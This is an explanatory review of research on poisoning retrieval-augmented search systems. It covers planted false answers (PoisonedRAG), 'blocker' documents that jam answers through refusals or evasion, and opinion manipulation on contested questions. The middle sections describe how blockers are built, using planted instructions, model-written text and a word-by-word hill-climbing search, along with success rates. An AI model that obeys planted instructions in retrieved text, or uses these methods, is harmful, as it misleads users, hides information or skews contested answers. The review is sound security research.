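# Jamming and opinion manipulation: poisoning attacks that make language-model search systems refuse, evade or take sides

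## How can a planted document steer a search system, and towards what ends?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents and a language model then writes an answer from the results. Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) introduced it in 2020, according to the review *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). A language model on its own can draw only on its training data, which becomes outdated and leaves out private material, whereas a RAG system can answer from yesterday's news or a company's own files. Bing, Perplexity and the AI Overviews in Google Search use RAG, as do many customer-service desks and assistants for doctors and lawyers.

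A language-model search system bases its answers on documents that somebody else may have written. An attacker who gets a document into the collection it searches, or alters one already there, may be able to change what the system tells people. Security researchers call this poisoning, and much of their early work concerned attackers who want one particular wrong answer. Jamming, by contrast, is poisoning meant to stop a system from usefully answering a question it would otherwise answer. Opinion manipulation is poisoning meant to change which side a system's answers take on a contested question.

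### From question to answer

A RAG system has three parts: a corpus, the collection of documents; a retriever, which scores documents against a question and passes on the best few; and a generator, the language model that writes the answer. Before anyone asks a question, the operator cuts each document into short passages, or chunks, and runs them through an embedding model, a neural network that turns each passage into a list of numbers called a vector. The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that lie close together. The operator stores the vectors in a database.

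When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the retriever compares it with the stored ones. A common score is the dot product. For a question q and a passage d,

score(q, d) = E(q) · E(d),

where E is the embedding model and the dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry, then add up the results. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the idea. If the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6), a passage at (0.7, 0.7) scores 0.98, while a passage at (0.1, −0.9) scores −0.46 and stays behind in the database. Many systems use cosine similarity instead, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors.

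The retriever passes on the k highest-scoring passages (the "top k"), and researchers often set k at five. Some systems add a reranker, another model that sorts a shortlist more carefully before the final selection. The system then builds a prompt from the question, the retrieved passages and some standing instructions. The generator writes its answer from that prompt, also drawing on its training. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) divides this sequence into eight steps and places poisoning at the step where documents enter the database, which can be long before the victim types a question.

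*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tests a system with a corpus of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. One of its test questions is who wrote the theme for *Mission: Impossible*. In the clean corpus, the best-scoring passages should be about the series, the films and their music, and a generator that receives them should correctly name Lalo Schifrin.

Now an attacker adds five short passages, each of which opens with the question and then credits John Williams. The attacker doesn't change the retriever, the generator or the 2.68 million original passages, including whatever Wikipedia has on Schifrin. But the planted passages match the question more closely than an encyclopaedia article does, so they tend to fill all five places in the prompt. Across the test questions for this corpus, 96% of the retrieved passages were planted. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, answered that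 John Williams wrote the theme.

### What a planted document has to achieve

Zou and colleagues treat the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker chooses texts to plant so as to maximise the share of target questions that get the attacker's answer, given that the generator receives only what the retriever selects. A planted text must therefore meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that it ranks in the top k results, because otherwise it has no effect. The generation condition is that it leads the generator to give the attacker's answer, even though most of the other passages in the prompt may be genuine.

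A planted document must be retrieved and then steer the output, and these two conditions can conflict. A bare copy of the question is about the best possible match for it, but contains nothing to steer the output. When Zou and colleagues planted such copies, the retriever picked them up every time, but the attack succeeded on 2% to 6% of questions. They also tried strings optimised purely to force a given output, which never reached the prompt and succeeded on 1% or 2%. Their own method therefore joins two pieces of text, one to secure retrieval and one to steer the output. When the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, the first piece is simply the question.

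Starting a planted passage with the target question works because any competent retriever must treat a question as similar to its own wording, and the passage remains similar if the rest of it stays on the same subject. Adding the question raised the false passages' share of retrieved results from 48% to 96% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries answered from Wikipedia, and from 36% to 89% on MS MARCO, whose documents come from the web. On HotpotQA, where a question needs facts from more than one article, false passages already made up 99% of results without the question, so the technique helps but isn't always needed.

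*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) borrowed the device for single documents, each meant to jam one question. The retriever ranked over 97% of these documents in its top five for the targeted question and never returned them for the other test questions. This helps an attacker, because an operator who spot-checks the system with unrelated questions will see nothing odd.

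Relying on exact wording also makes these attacks fragile. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confundo* that most experiments use very short documents, which the system indexes whole. A practical system splits longer documents into chunks, and a split can separate the part of the planted text that attracts the retriever from the part that sways the generator. Users also phrase questions in their own way, and in the *Confundo* tests even slight rewording could halve an attack's effectiveness. Zou and colleagues had found a smaller loss when GPT-4 reworded the questions, with success on Natural Questions falling from 97% to 87%.

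The generation condition gets harder as the share of honest text in the prompt grows. Zou and colleagues screened their passages by checking that each one, as the only context, produced the false answer. Then they varied how many of the five retrieved passages were planted, here for the attacker without access to the retriever:

| Success rate by number of planted passages among the five retrieved | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
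|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

An attacker does not need to plant a majority of the passages, since the attack still succeeded about half the time with one planted passage against four genuine ones. On some questions, though, genuine passages do prevent the attack from working. When GPT-4 was asked who wrote "What Child Is This?", it received a planted passage that credited John Newton and a genuine one that named William Chatterton Dix, and it answered Dix.

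### PoisonedRAG and what came after it

Most of the later work builds on the attack in that paper, also called PoisonedRAG. The attack is now old, dating from February 2024, and was tested on generators such as GPT-4, PaLM 2 and LLaMA-2. The attacker picked a question with a short factual answer, chose a wrong answer, and planted five texts. Across eight generators and 100 target questions from each of the three datasets, success rates ranged from 88% to 99% for an attacker with no access to the retriever.

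Those numbers come from a set-up that favoured the attacker. The attacker planted five texts and the system retrieved five passages, so the prompt often held no honest text, as in the right-hand column of the table. Even without the attack, the system answered only 70% to 83% of the target questions correctly. The researchers also counted a success whenever the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the output. When they read the answers, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. Some planted texts had set their claim in "an alternate universe", and GPT-4 repeated that detail alongside the correct answer.

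Later attacks use fewer planted texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) and *ToxicRAG* (2026) both limit the attacker to one per question. The aim is still to make the system give a wrong answer that the attacker has chosen.

### Who could plant a document, and what they know

How an attacker can plant a document depends on where the corpus comes from. If it includes Wikipedia, anyone can edit a page; Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that 6.5% of Wikipedia documents are open to malicious editing. If it includes the web, an attacker can put up a site or post fake news. Customers write reviews and fill in feedback forms, which companies feed into summarising tools, and employees can add files to an internal knowledge base. Researchers assume these openings when they design experiments, which is not evidence that anyone has used them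 against public systems.

In most of these settings, the attacker can add text but cannot remove anyone else's. A restaurant owner can post a review on Yelp and keep editing it, but the bad reviews stay up and the retriever will keep finding them. Shafran and colleagues also limit their attacker to a single document, because a burst of fake reviews is easy to spot. Attacks under these limits always fall in the left-hand column of the table.

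Researchers classify attackers as white-box or black-box. A white-box attacker knows something of the models' internals, such as the retriever's parameters. Attackers can often obtain these parameters because many operators use a retriever that anyone can download; NVIDIA's ChatRTX comes with a public one by default. A black-box attacker has no such access. Arzanipour and colleagues also classify attackers by whether they already know part of the corpus or the training data, which gives four types. The weakest is an outsider who sees only the system's answers, and the strongest is an insider with access to both the models and the data.

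Papers use "black-box" for different levels of access. In PoisonedRAG and *Confundo*, the attacker cannot send the system questions, so has to plant the text without testing it there. Shafran and colleagues let the attacker ask questions repeatedly and adjust the document after each answer. So do Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *FlippedRAG*, where the attacker also uses the replies to build a working imitation of the retriever. *ToxicRAG* describes its setting as black-box but not knowledge-free, since the attacker knows the target question and tests drafts on a stand-in model. Nearly all these attackers know the question in advance or can guess it closely. Shafran and colleagues defend this assumption with cases such as standard questionnaires, where the phrasing hardly varies. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) relaxes it by having the attacker choose a topic and target unseen questions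 about it.

An attacker may gain little from knowing the retriever's parameters. With PaLM 2 as the generator, PoisonedRAG had a 97% success rate on Natural Questions with or without them, and on HotpotQA the black-box version, which doesn't use them, did slightly better (99% against 94%). Including the question's own wording in the planted document already provided most of the benefit that the parameters could offer.

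### What the attacker may want

The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) separates targeted attacks, which steer a system towards a set response to chosen questions, from untargeted ones, which make it worse in general. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) sorts 13 attacks into targeted poisoning, denial of service, and denial of service set off by a trigger. A document that stops a system from answering one chosen question is targeted under the survey's definition and denial of service under the benchmark's. For jamming and opinion manipulation, it is more useful to sort attacks into four types by what the attacker wants the reader to end up with.

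The attacker may want a chosen false answer, such as John Williams for the *Mission: Impossible* theme.

An attacker may want the system to give no answer. Shafran and colleagues asked a system how many seasons of the series *Goliath* there are on Amazon. It answered at first, but after they added one planted document, often called a blocker, it apologised and said its documents did not give the number. An explicit refusal like this, or a statement that the system does not know, is a hard failure.

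Jamming can also produce a fluent answer that doesn't give readers the information they asked for, which Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call a soft failure in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*. In their example, a poisoned system is asked about the origin of the song "Hotel California". It discusses the song and mentions conflicts between sources that the attacker has made up, but never commits to an answer.

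Finally, the attacker may want the answer to take a side. Chen and colleagues give the example "Should abortion be legal?". A clean system typically retrieves documents from several viewpoints and writes a neutral summary. After poisoning, the retrieved documents all favour one position, and the answer leans the same way. Documents that argue for the preferred side usually exist already, so the attacker only has to make them rank higher.

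A related aim is advertising. In *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, the planted documents link a named entity to a claimed benefit so that the system recommends that entity.

Unlike the other three, the false answer can be checked against known facts, such as who composed a theme tune. Chen and colleagues argue that fact-checking, together with the training that language models already receive, can correct such errors. The PoisonedRAG results suggest that generators seldom do this unaided, but an operator can add a step to check the claim.

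A refusal makes only one claim, that the documents do not contain the answer. In a jammed system that claim is false, and an operator could find this out by comparing the refusal with the retrieved passages. The reader sees only the refusal, which looks normal because language models often refuse for lack of information or for safety. Empty answers are even harder to catch, because much of the background in them can be true. Zhang and colleagues expect users to blame gaps in the sources rather than an attacker, which would also delay any investigation.

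Each statement in a slanted answer may pass a fact-check on its own. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) describes a set of one-sided documents built for an experiment on contested questions. Reviewers examined a sample of 252 and, after settling their disagreements, judged that all of them made verifiable claims supported by the supplied sources and clearly took one side.

This helps explain why some attackers would rather not plant a lie. A business owner with bad reviews on Tripadvisor only needs an AI summary to leave out the complaints, whereas any guest could contradict a summary that called the place excellent. Someone with a criminal record gains more from a system that finds nothing than from a false biography. Shafran and colleagues give both examples, along with an employee who wants to hide customer complaints and a party that wants to keep facts out of a legal document review. A campaign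 on a contested policy would gain nothing from silence, and a false statistic could embarrass it, but it would benefit if answers to voters' questions consistently favored its side.

### Poisoning and prompt injection

In prompt injection, a better-known attack on language models, the attacker slips an instruction into the text that a model receives, and the model follows it as if its operator or user had given it. In the indirect form, the instruction sits in a web page, an email or another document that the system later reads. Poisoning of the PoisonedRAG kind uses a passage that looks like information and contains no instructions. The generator draws on that passage for its answer, as RAG systems are designed to do.

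Researchers draw the line between poisoning and prompt injection in different places. Mu and colleagues list data poisoning and indirect attacks, which include prompt injection through outside documents, as separate threats to the same stage of the system. Shafran and colleagues call RAG poisoning a form of indirect prompt injection, made harder because the retriever has to pick up the document. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) defines knowledge poisoning as the insertion of content before retrieval, where it can keep working across many questions and sessions. By that definition, a planted document that contains an instruction is both poisoning and prompt injection.

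Zou and colleagues planted texts that combined the target question with an order to give the false answer. These succeeded on 62% of questions from Natural Questions, 71% from MS MARCO and 93% from HotpotQA, while their passages of false information succeeded on 97%, 91% and 99%. Shafran and colleagues tested an explicit instruction as one of three ways to make a system refuse. The instruction was easy to produce, but it works only against models that obey commands found in retrieved text, and developers now train models to ignore those commands. A passage that credits the wrong composer or argues for one side of a policy contains no such command.

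## When does an answer count as jammed, or as shifted in stance?

Researchers usually report a poisoning attack's effect as its attack success rate, the share of target questions on which the attacker got the desired result. That figure depends on how they test for success. The test for a planted falsehood can be simple. Zou and colleagues, for example, searched each output for the false answer. Jamming and opinion manipulation need different tests, because a refusal can take many forms and an evasive or slanted answer may contain all the right facts.

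### Counting refusals

Shafran and colleagues count a question as jammed if the system answered it before they planted their document but doesn't answer it afterwards. The first answer doesn't have to be correct. They leave out questions the system didn't answer beforehand, since an attacker has no reason to jam them.

Suppose a researcher asks 100 questions and the clean system answers 80. After poisoning, it stops answering 48 of those 80, so the jamming rate is 48/80, or 60%. If the other 20 questions also stayed unanswered, including them would raise the rate to (48 + 20)/100, or 68%, by counting 20 failures the attack didn't cause.

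Shafran and colleagues' experiments excluded between 7 and 51 of every 100 questions, the ones that clean systems left unanswered. This happened partly because the operator instructed the generator to use only the retrieved text and to admit when that text wasn't enough. Meta's Llama 3.1 left 51 unanswered on Natural Questions. One of its jamming rates there was 67%, or about 33 of the remaining 49 questions. Counting all 100 would have given 84%. The exclusions also mean that rates for two models cover different questions, and a cautious model's rate probably covers only the questions its documents answer most plainly.

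The test doesn't measure whether answers are correct. A question therefore counts as jammed when a refusal replaces a wrong answer, even though the reader may be better off, but not when a wrong answer replaces a right one.

A planted document also takes up one of the five places in the prompt, so a question might go unanswered because a useful passage dropped out. Shafran and colleagues tested this with four genuine passages and no planted one. Between 0% and 10% of questions lost their answers, depending on the generator, far fewer than with the planted document. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by retrieving one extra passage during attacks, so no genuine passage is pushed out.

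### Why researchers use a judge model

Shafran and colleagues found that embedding similarity, though quick to compute, doesn't show whether a response answers its question. They turned each response into a vector, as a retriever does with passages, and compared it with a typical refusal and with the clean answer. The jammed system's apology about *Goliath*, for example, had a similarity of 0.34 to the target refusal and 0.78 to the clean answer. Embeddings mostly capture subject matter, so a long apology about *Goliath* is closer to an answer about *Goliath* than to a short, general refusal. Across all their responses, neither similarity separated jammed questions from unjammed ones, and no weighted sum of the two did so reliably.

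The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo as a judge model, a separate language model that labels answers. It received the question and the response and replied yes or no. They instructed it, using labelled examples, to accept wrong answers and answers with a caveat. As a second check, they searched for the phrase "I don't know", which the system had been instructed to use.

Shafran and colleagues then read more than 100 pairs of questions and responses, and their labels matched the judge's on at least 90%. In one mismatch, the system had named Johann Sebastian Bach as the greatest English composer of the Baroque. The judge marked this as a refusal, but it is an answer, though an incorrect one because Bach was German. In another, the system said it didn't know who sang "If Loving You Is Wrong", then named Luther Ingram and Millie Jackson as singers who had performed it. The judge labelled this an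 answer and the human reader did not. The phrase search also labels it a non-answer, although the person asking would have learned something from it.

An overall agreement figure doesn't show which way the errors go, which matters most when a jamming rate is low. Of 80 questions, if 48 are jammed, a judge that mislabels a tenth of refusals and a tenth of answers would count about 46, because most of its errors cancel out. If only four are jammed, the same judge would count about 11, nearly three times the true number. The real judge must be better than this at recognising ordinary answers, since some of the rates that Shafran and colleagues measured were zero. Still, the judge's errors alone could produce a difference of two or three percentage points between low rates.

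### Scoring answers that say very little

A yes-or-no test has no category for soft failures, so Zhang and colleagues grade each response from 1 to 5 on an Answer Utility Score. GPT-4.1 mini assigns the score based on whether the response solves the problem, whether it contains specific facts, and how much of it is new information rather than padding.

| Score | Description of the response |
|---|---|
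| 5.0 | Solves the problem concisely and accurately, with specific facts |
| 4.0–4.9 | Answers the question, with a little unnecessary material |
| 3.6–3.9 | Gives relevant background but is imprecise or omits details needed for a full answer |
| 2.0–3.5 | Soft failure: fluent and on topic, but avoids committing to key facts or relies on background and disclaimers |
| 1.0–1.9 | Hard failure: refuses, or reports that it lacks information |

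A question enters the test only if the clean answer scores at least 4.0, a rule that removed between 5 and 33 of every 100 questions. The soft-failure rate is the share of poisoned answers that score from 2.0 to 3.5, and the hard-failure rate is the share that score below 2.0. Zhang and colleagues also report the average distance from 3.0, the score their attack is meant to produce.

Under these cut-offs, an answer that drops from 4.0 to 3.5 counts as a soft failure, but one with a larger drop, from 5.0 to 3.7, counts as neither kind of failure. The rubric also has no obvious score for an answer that is fluent, specific and false. High scores require accuracy, but the judge is given only the question and the response, so it must rely on prior knowledge rather than a reference answer.

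Even the hard-failure range doesn't match every other definition of a refusal. Zhang and colleagues ran a refusal classifier from JailbreakBench, a test suite for attacks that try to get harmful output from models, and found almost no refusals in any of their experiments. Yet about 14% of responses from two generators on HotpotQA had utility scores in the hard range. This is probably because a statement such as "the documents don't say" counts as a hard failure on the utility scale, but the classifier was built to find a different kind of refusal.

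To test the judge, four graduate students scored 50 responses from each of three question sets without knowing which documents were part of an attack. On Natural Questions, they put 96.5% of responses in the soft range, compared with 94% for GPT-4.1 mini, and the gap was under two points on the other two sets. This match is weaker evidence than it seems because nearly all the responses were soft failures, so a judge that gave every response that label would have missed the human figures by only four to eight points. Human and machine scores for individual responses, which are more informative, had correlations of about 0.8. The students also agreed well with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79 to 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

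GPT-4.1 mini also guides the attack, which keeps rewriting its document until the model scores the response near 3.0. The attack could therefore exploit quirks in the model's scoring without making answers any less useful to people. Zhang and colleagues repeated the scoring with other judges on Natural Questions. The soft-failure rate was 90.9% with GPT-4.1 mini, 89.4% with Qwen3-235B, 83.7% with Llama-3-70B and 80.8% with the full GPT-4.1. The rate was highest with the model that had guided the attack, but it was above 80% with every judge.

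### Measuring which side an answer takes

For contested questions, the judge labels each answer as pro, neutral or con. Chen and colleagues use Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, which they chose for its large size. Their opinion manipulation success rate is the share of topics on which the poisoned answer is closer to the attacker's side than the clean answer was. If the attacker wants "pro", a move from con to neutral, or from either to pro, counts as a success. Their average stance variation codes con as 0, neutral as 1 and pro as 2, then averages the change between the clean and poisoned answers. Movement toward the attacker's side is positive, so the measure can run from −2 to +2.

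*Factual Yet One-Sided* measures the answers' overall leaning instead. It codes pro as +1, neutral as 0 and con as −1, and takes the average:

stance score = (pro answers − con answers) / (pro + neutral + con answers).

A score of +1 means every answer is pro, and −1 means every answer is con. A score of 0 can mean all the answers are neutral, or half are pro and half are con. The judge comes from a different model family than the generator, so that no model grades answers from its own family.

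Here is a made-up set of eight questions in which the attacker wants "pro":

| Question | Clean answer | Poisoned answer | Success? | Change towards pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | con | pro | yes | +2 |
| 2 | con | neutral | yes | +1 |
| 3 | con | con | no | 0 |
| 4 | neutral | pro | yes | +1 |
| 5 | neutral | pro | yes | +1 |
| 6 | neutral | neutral | no | 0 |
| 7 | neutral | con | no | −1 |
| 8 | pro | pro | no | 0 |

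The manipulation success rate is 4/8, or 50%. The changes add up to 4, so the average stance variation is 4/8, or 0.5. The stance score goes from (1 − 3)/8 = −0.25 to (4 − 2)/8 = +0.25, also a change of 0.5. The average stance variation and the change in stance score are always equal when the questions are the same and the target is "pro", because the two coding schemes differ only by a constant. For a "con" target, they have opposite signs.

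The success rate does not reflect the two-step move on question 1 or the backfire on question 7. It also differs from the attack's formal goal, which Chen and colleagues define as maximising the share of answers that express the attacker's stance. That share is also 4/8 here, but it includes question 8, where the attack changed nothing, and leaves out question 2.

Question 8 could not have counted as a success, because its clean answer was already pro. Judging by their figures, Chen and colleagues seem to leave such topics in the denominator. They tested 30 topics. With Llama-3 as the generator and "con" as the target, they report a success rate of 53.33%, or 16 topics, and an average variation of 0.70, or 21 steps in total. Sixteen successes can add up to 21 steps only if at least five of them moved two steps, from pro to con, so at least five clean answers were already pro and no attack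 could have pushed them further that way. Yet the success rates for the "pro" target are still fractions of 30. One of those rates was also 53.33%, and excluding those five topics would raise it to at least 16/25, or 64%.

Shafran and colleagues exclude questions on which their attack cannot succeed, but Chen and colleagues do not, so a 50% jamming rate and a 50% manipulation rate don't represent equally strong attacks.

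### Why a refusal is not a neutral answer

A system may refuse to answer a contested question. *Factual Yet One-Sided* leaves refusals out of the stance score, along with answers blocked by a content filter and cases where software couldn't read the judge's label, and reports the number of each separately. None of the three expresses a stance, so coding them as 0 would pull the score towards the middle.

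Suppose the example had two more questions, both with clean answers on the con side, and the poisoned system refused to answer them. If the researcher coded the refusals as neutral, both would count as moves from con to neutral. The success rate would rise from 50% to 60% and the average variation from 0.5 to 0.6, although the attacker would have gained no new support. A system that refused every question would score exactly 0 and appear perfectly balanced. A defence that made the generator refuse more often would therefore appear to remove bias.

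Leaving refusals out can also distort the measured shift, unless the researcher removes the same questions from the clean results. The clean stance score for all ten questions is (1 − 5)/10 = −0.4, and the poisoned score for the eight answered questions is +0.25, which gives a shift of 0.65. On the eight questions answered both times, the shift is 0.5. The other 0.15 comes from dropping two questions whose clean answers were con. *Factual Yet One-Sided* uses paired comparisons of this kind to measure the effect of a defence.

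### How precise are the rates?

The 53.33% success rate is imprecise because it comes from only 30 topics, with the attack succeeding on 16. If the topics are a random draw from a larger pool, the standard error is √(0.533 × 0.467 / 30), or about 9 percentage points. The Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives a 95% interval of roughly 36% to 70% for the attack's success rate across that pool.

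Small differences between attacks are therefore weak evidence that one is better. Chen and colleagues compare their full method with a simpler version that doesn't imitate the system's retriever. For the "pro" target, the full method succeeded on 16 topics and the simpler one on 13. Both ran on the same topics, so a paired test could detect a smaller difference than the two separate intervals suggest. But even if the full method succeeded on three topics where the simpler one failed, and the reverse never happened, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided one time in four. The full method's advantage appears for all four retrievers and both targets, which is better evidence than any single comparison.

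Answers also vary from one run to the next. When Chen and colleagues put each topic to a clean system twice, between 6.7% and 10% of the second answers (two to three topics out of 30) counted as successful manipulation, even though there was no attack. The paper's tables also give two success rates, 53.33% and 63.33%, for what appears to be the same experiment, with identical retrieval figures. The difference is three topics, which is no larger than the variation seen without an attack.

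Repeating an experiment on the same questions doesn't remove the sampling error. Zhang and colleagues report a soft-failure rate of 92.27% for one generator on Natural Questions, with a standard deviation of 1.67 points over three runs. The test used the 69 questions left after exclusions. The small spread shows that the attack gives similar results each time on those questions, but with about 64 soft failures in 69, the 95% interval for the rate on similar questions is roughly 84% to 97%.

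*Factual Yet One-Sided* uses 210 contested questions and estimates the uncertainty in its stance score with a bootstrap. The researchers repeatedly draw a random set of topics from the original ones, allowing duplicates, and recompute the score to see how much it varies. With 210 valid answers, the margin of error is at most about 0.14, compared with 0.36 for 30 answers. The bootstrap accounts only for the choice of topics. It would not detect a judge that consistently mistook mild support for neutrality, because that error would affect every redrawn set in the same way.

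### Cases that strain the definitions

Zhang and colleagues give an example of hedging on a settled question. Asked where the film *The Great Outdoors* takes place, the clean system answers Bass Lake, California, and gets a utility score of 5.0. The poisoned system mentions Bass Lake along with two other lakes, refers to conflicting archives and suggests checking several sources. It scores 2.8. A text match for the correct answer would pass this response, and a yes-or-no judge told to accept uncertain answers might pass it too. Its low utility score marks it as a failure, which seems right because the reader still doesn't know where the film is set.

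"Should abortion be legal?" calls for the opposite judgement. Chen and colleagues expect a clean system to report the disagreement and decline to pick a side. Read literally, the utility rubric could place that response in the soft-failure range for avoiding commitment. Requiring clean answers to score at least 4.0 gives some protection, since it removes questions where the judge already rates the clean system's answer as evasive. Some questions fall in between, such as some in the FiQA test set, which covers financial advice, where a warning that the answer depends on the person's circumstances can be the most useful part. The difference from *The Great Outdoors* is that the attacker invented that disagreement, but a judge given only the question and the response may be unable to determine whether a disagreement is real.

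A related weakness of stance measures is that they record movement towards a side but not whether that movement did harm. If a clean answer argues only the con side and the poisoned answer presents both sides, the manipulation success rate counts this as a success for the pro attacker, although many readers would prefer the poisoned one.

Refusals can also favour a side without changing the stance of any answer. For example, a clean system might give five pro and five con answers to ten questions about a referendum, for a stance score of 0. An attacker then jams three of the questions that had con answers. A paired comparison finds no shift, because the seven remaining answers are unchanged. But a voter who asks all ten questions now gets five pro answers and two con answers, a score of +0.43. A researcher could detect a problem from the total number of refusals, but to find out which side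 it helped, they have to sort the refusals by the stance of the clean answers they replaced.

A model may lean one way before anyone poisons its corpus. *Factual Yet One-Sided* warns that when this leaning matches the planted documents, the stance of the model's answers may reflect both. Suppose the stance score is +0.2 before poisoning, and a pro attack raises it to +0.4 while a con attack lowers it to −0.1. The pro attack looks much stronger from the final scores alone, but it moved the score by 0.2 and the con attack moved it by 0.3. Chen and colleagues separate the effect of the attack from the starting point by testing both directions against a clean baseline.

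A prior leaning also makes defences harder to measure. *Factual Yet One-Sided* scores a defence by how much closer it brings the stance score to 0. If a defence took the pro-poisoned system from +0.4 to −0.1, the improvement would be 0.3, yet the answers would now be 0.3 from the clean score of +0.2, compared with 0.2 after the attack. Whether that counts as a repair depends on whether the operator wants balanced answers or the system's original ones.

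Zero has no fixed political meaning either, because "pro" depends on how the question is worded. Someone who supports legal abortion is "pro" if the question is "Should abortion be legal?" but "con" if it is "Should abortion be banned?", so an average over many topics may mix progressive and conservative positions under the same sign. A campaign that pushed every answer towards one party could therefore leave the average unchanged. To detect it, a researcher would have to code each answer by the side it helps, as Chen and colleagues do when they measure change towards the attacker's target on each topic.

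## How does one document make a system refuse to answer?

To make a system refuse, a planted document has to outweigh the genuine passages retrieved with it, which may well contain the answer. Shafran and colleagues designed their blocker documents for this situation. Like a PoisonedRAG text, a blocker opens with the target question so that the system will retrieve it. The rest has to make the generator refuse a question it could otherwise answer.

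Shafran and colleagues tried to produce three familiar kinds of refusal. The system may reply that the retrieved text doesn't contain enough information, that an answer could encourage harm, or that it cannot give out false or misleading information. These are all hard failures, and the soft failures that Zhang and colleagues study need a different kind of document.

### Three ways to induce a refusal

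The simplest way is to plant an instruction telling the generator to ignore the other passages and reply only with the chosen refusal. This takes no computing, and the text reads like ordinary English.

An attacker can also ask another language model to write the text. Shafran and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the question and the desired refusal, and asked for about 30 words that would lead a reader to give that refusal. They tested each draft on the same model and allowed up to ten attempts. Most drafts contained no instructions. For a question about where *Daddy's Home 2* was filmed, GPT-4 Turbo wrote that details of the location were hard to come by, and the system stopped answering the question.

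The quality of these texts depends on the model that writes them. Given the same task, Claude 3 Opus described the film and named its stars, and the system kept answering. Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus halved the success rate on average. GPT-4 Turbo also declined some requests, including one about why France aided the United States in its war of independence.

Shafran and colleagues' own method builds the text with a black-box search that replaces one word at a time. It doesn't need an instruction or a second language model to write the text, but it produces gibberish.

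### The search as an optimisation loop

The search works on tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. It starts from the target question followed by 50 exclamation marks, and then repeats these steps:

1. Pick one of the 50 positions at random.
2. Draw 32 replacement tokens and make a version of the document with each. The draw favours tokens that are frequent in ordinary text but leaves out the 100 most common, which almost never help.
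3. Put each version into the corpus in turn, ask the system the target question and record its response.
4. Turn every response into a vector and measure how similar it is to the target refusal.
5. Keep the version whose response came closest. If no replacement did better than the current document, keep that.

The attacker is looking for the document d that maximises

similarity(E′(A(d)), E′(R)),

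where A(d) is the system's response when d is in the corpus, R is the target refusal, and E′ is an embedding model of the attacker's own, which need not match the system's retriever. Suppose the response to the current document has a similarity of 0.40 to the refusal, and the best of the 32 replacements raises it to 0.46. The search keeps that replacement and moves on to another position. Computer scientists call this hill climbing. The attacker needs no theory of why a string works and sees nothing but the system's responses.

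The loop ends after 1,000 rounds, after 100 rounds without a change, or as soon as "I don't know" appears in a response. It took 160 rounds on average, with 32 new versions in each round, so a single blocker required more than 5,000 questions. For the smaller models, a round took about 8 seconds on two graphics processors, so a blocker took roughly 21 minutes.

Those timings assume that the attacker's edits take effect at once. On a public service, each version would first have to enter the search index. If the service updated its index every hour, 5,000 tests would take about seven months. The operator might also notice somebody asking the same question thousands of times.

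On average, the search left 78% of the 50 exclamation marks in place and replaced about 11, but those replacements mattered. Shafran and colleagues also tested the starting document, with all 50 exclamation marks, on a subset of questions. It jammed none of them for Vicuna-7B, 7% to 10% for Mistral and 22% to 24% for Llama-2-7B, so some of the jamming of Llama-2-7B did not depend on the search.

### How often blockers worked

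Shafran and colleagues sampled 100 questions each from Natural Questions and MS MARCO. They tested two retrievers, GTR-base and Contriever, and six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For each question, the retriever passed five passages to the model. Nearly all the blocker documents reached the prompt for their target question, and they ranked first for 82% of the Natural Questions set and 50% of the MS MARCO set.

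The search method jammed between 28% and 73% of questions, depending on the model, retriever, dataset and kind of refusal. Planted instructions jammed between 5% and 90%, and text written by GPT-4 Turbo jammed between 1% and 53%. The table gives the results for Natural Questions with Contriever. Each cell shows the jamming rates for the three kinds of refusal in this order: too little information, unsafe, misleading.

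| Generator | Planted instruction | Model-written text | Black-box search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 87% / 80% / 38% | 47% / 32% / 30% | 61% / 68% / 67% |
| Llama-2-13B | 87% / 61% / 61% | 47% / 25% / 32% | 60% / 56% / 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% / 47% / 55% | 53% / 33% / 39% | 67% / 73% / 63% |
| Vicuna-7B | 77% / 82% / 22% | 28% / 19% / 18% | 45% / 51% / 50% |
| Vicuna-13B | 86% / 50% / 50% | 20% / 11% / 8% | 50% / 42% / 46% |
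| Mistral-7B | 82% / 21% / 23% | 29% / 19% / 15% | 34% / 45% / 35% |

Planted instructions worked best when they told the model to say it lacked information. Mistral did so for 82% of questions, but an instruction to call the question unsafe suppressed only 21% of answers. The search's success depended much less on the kind of refusal, partly because a response counts as jammed whatever reason it gives. On MS MARCO, the search outperformed the planted instruction in 24 of the 36 combinations of model, retriever and refusal.

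*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* re-ran all three methods with the newer GPT-4o mini as the generator and found a different ranking. On Natural Questions, model-written text succeeded on 87% of questions, instructions on 85% and the search on 59%. But the benchmark's attacker planted more texts. There must have been five per question, because the retrieval scores reach 1.00 with five passages retrieved. Five texts that all describe the answer as unavailable leave little or no space for a genuine passage.

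Planting more documents doesn't always strengthen the attack. When Shafran and colleagues planted two search-built blockers for the same question instead of one, the jamming rate fell from 66% to 44% on Llama-2-7B and from 47% to 22% on Mistral. They had optimised each blocker separately, and they suspect that the strings interfere with each other.

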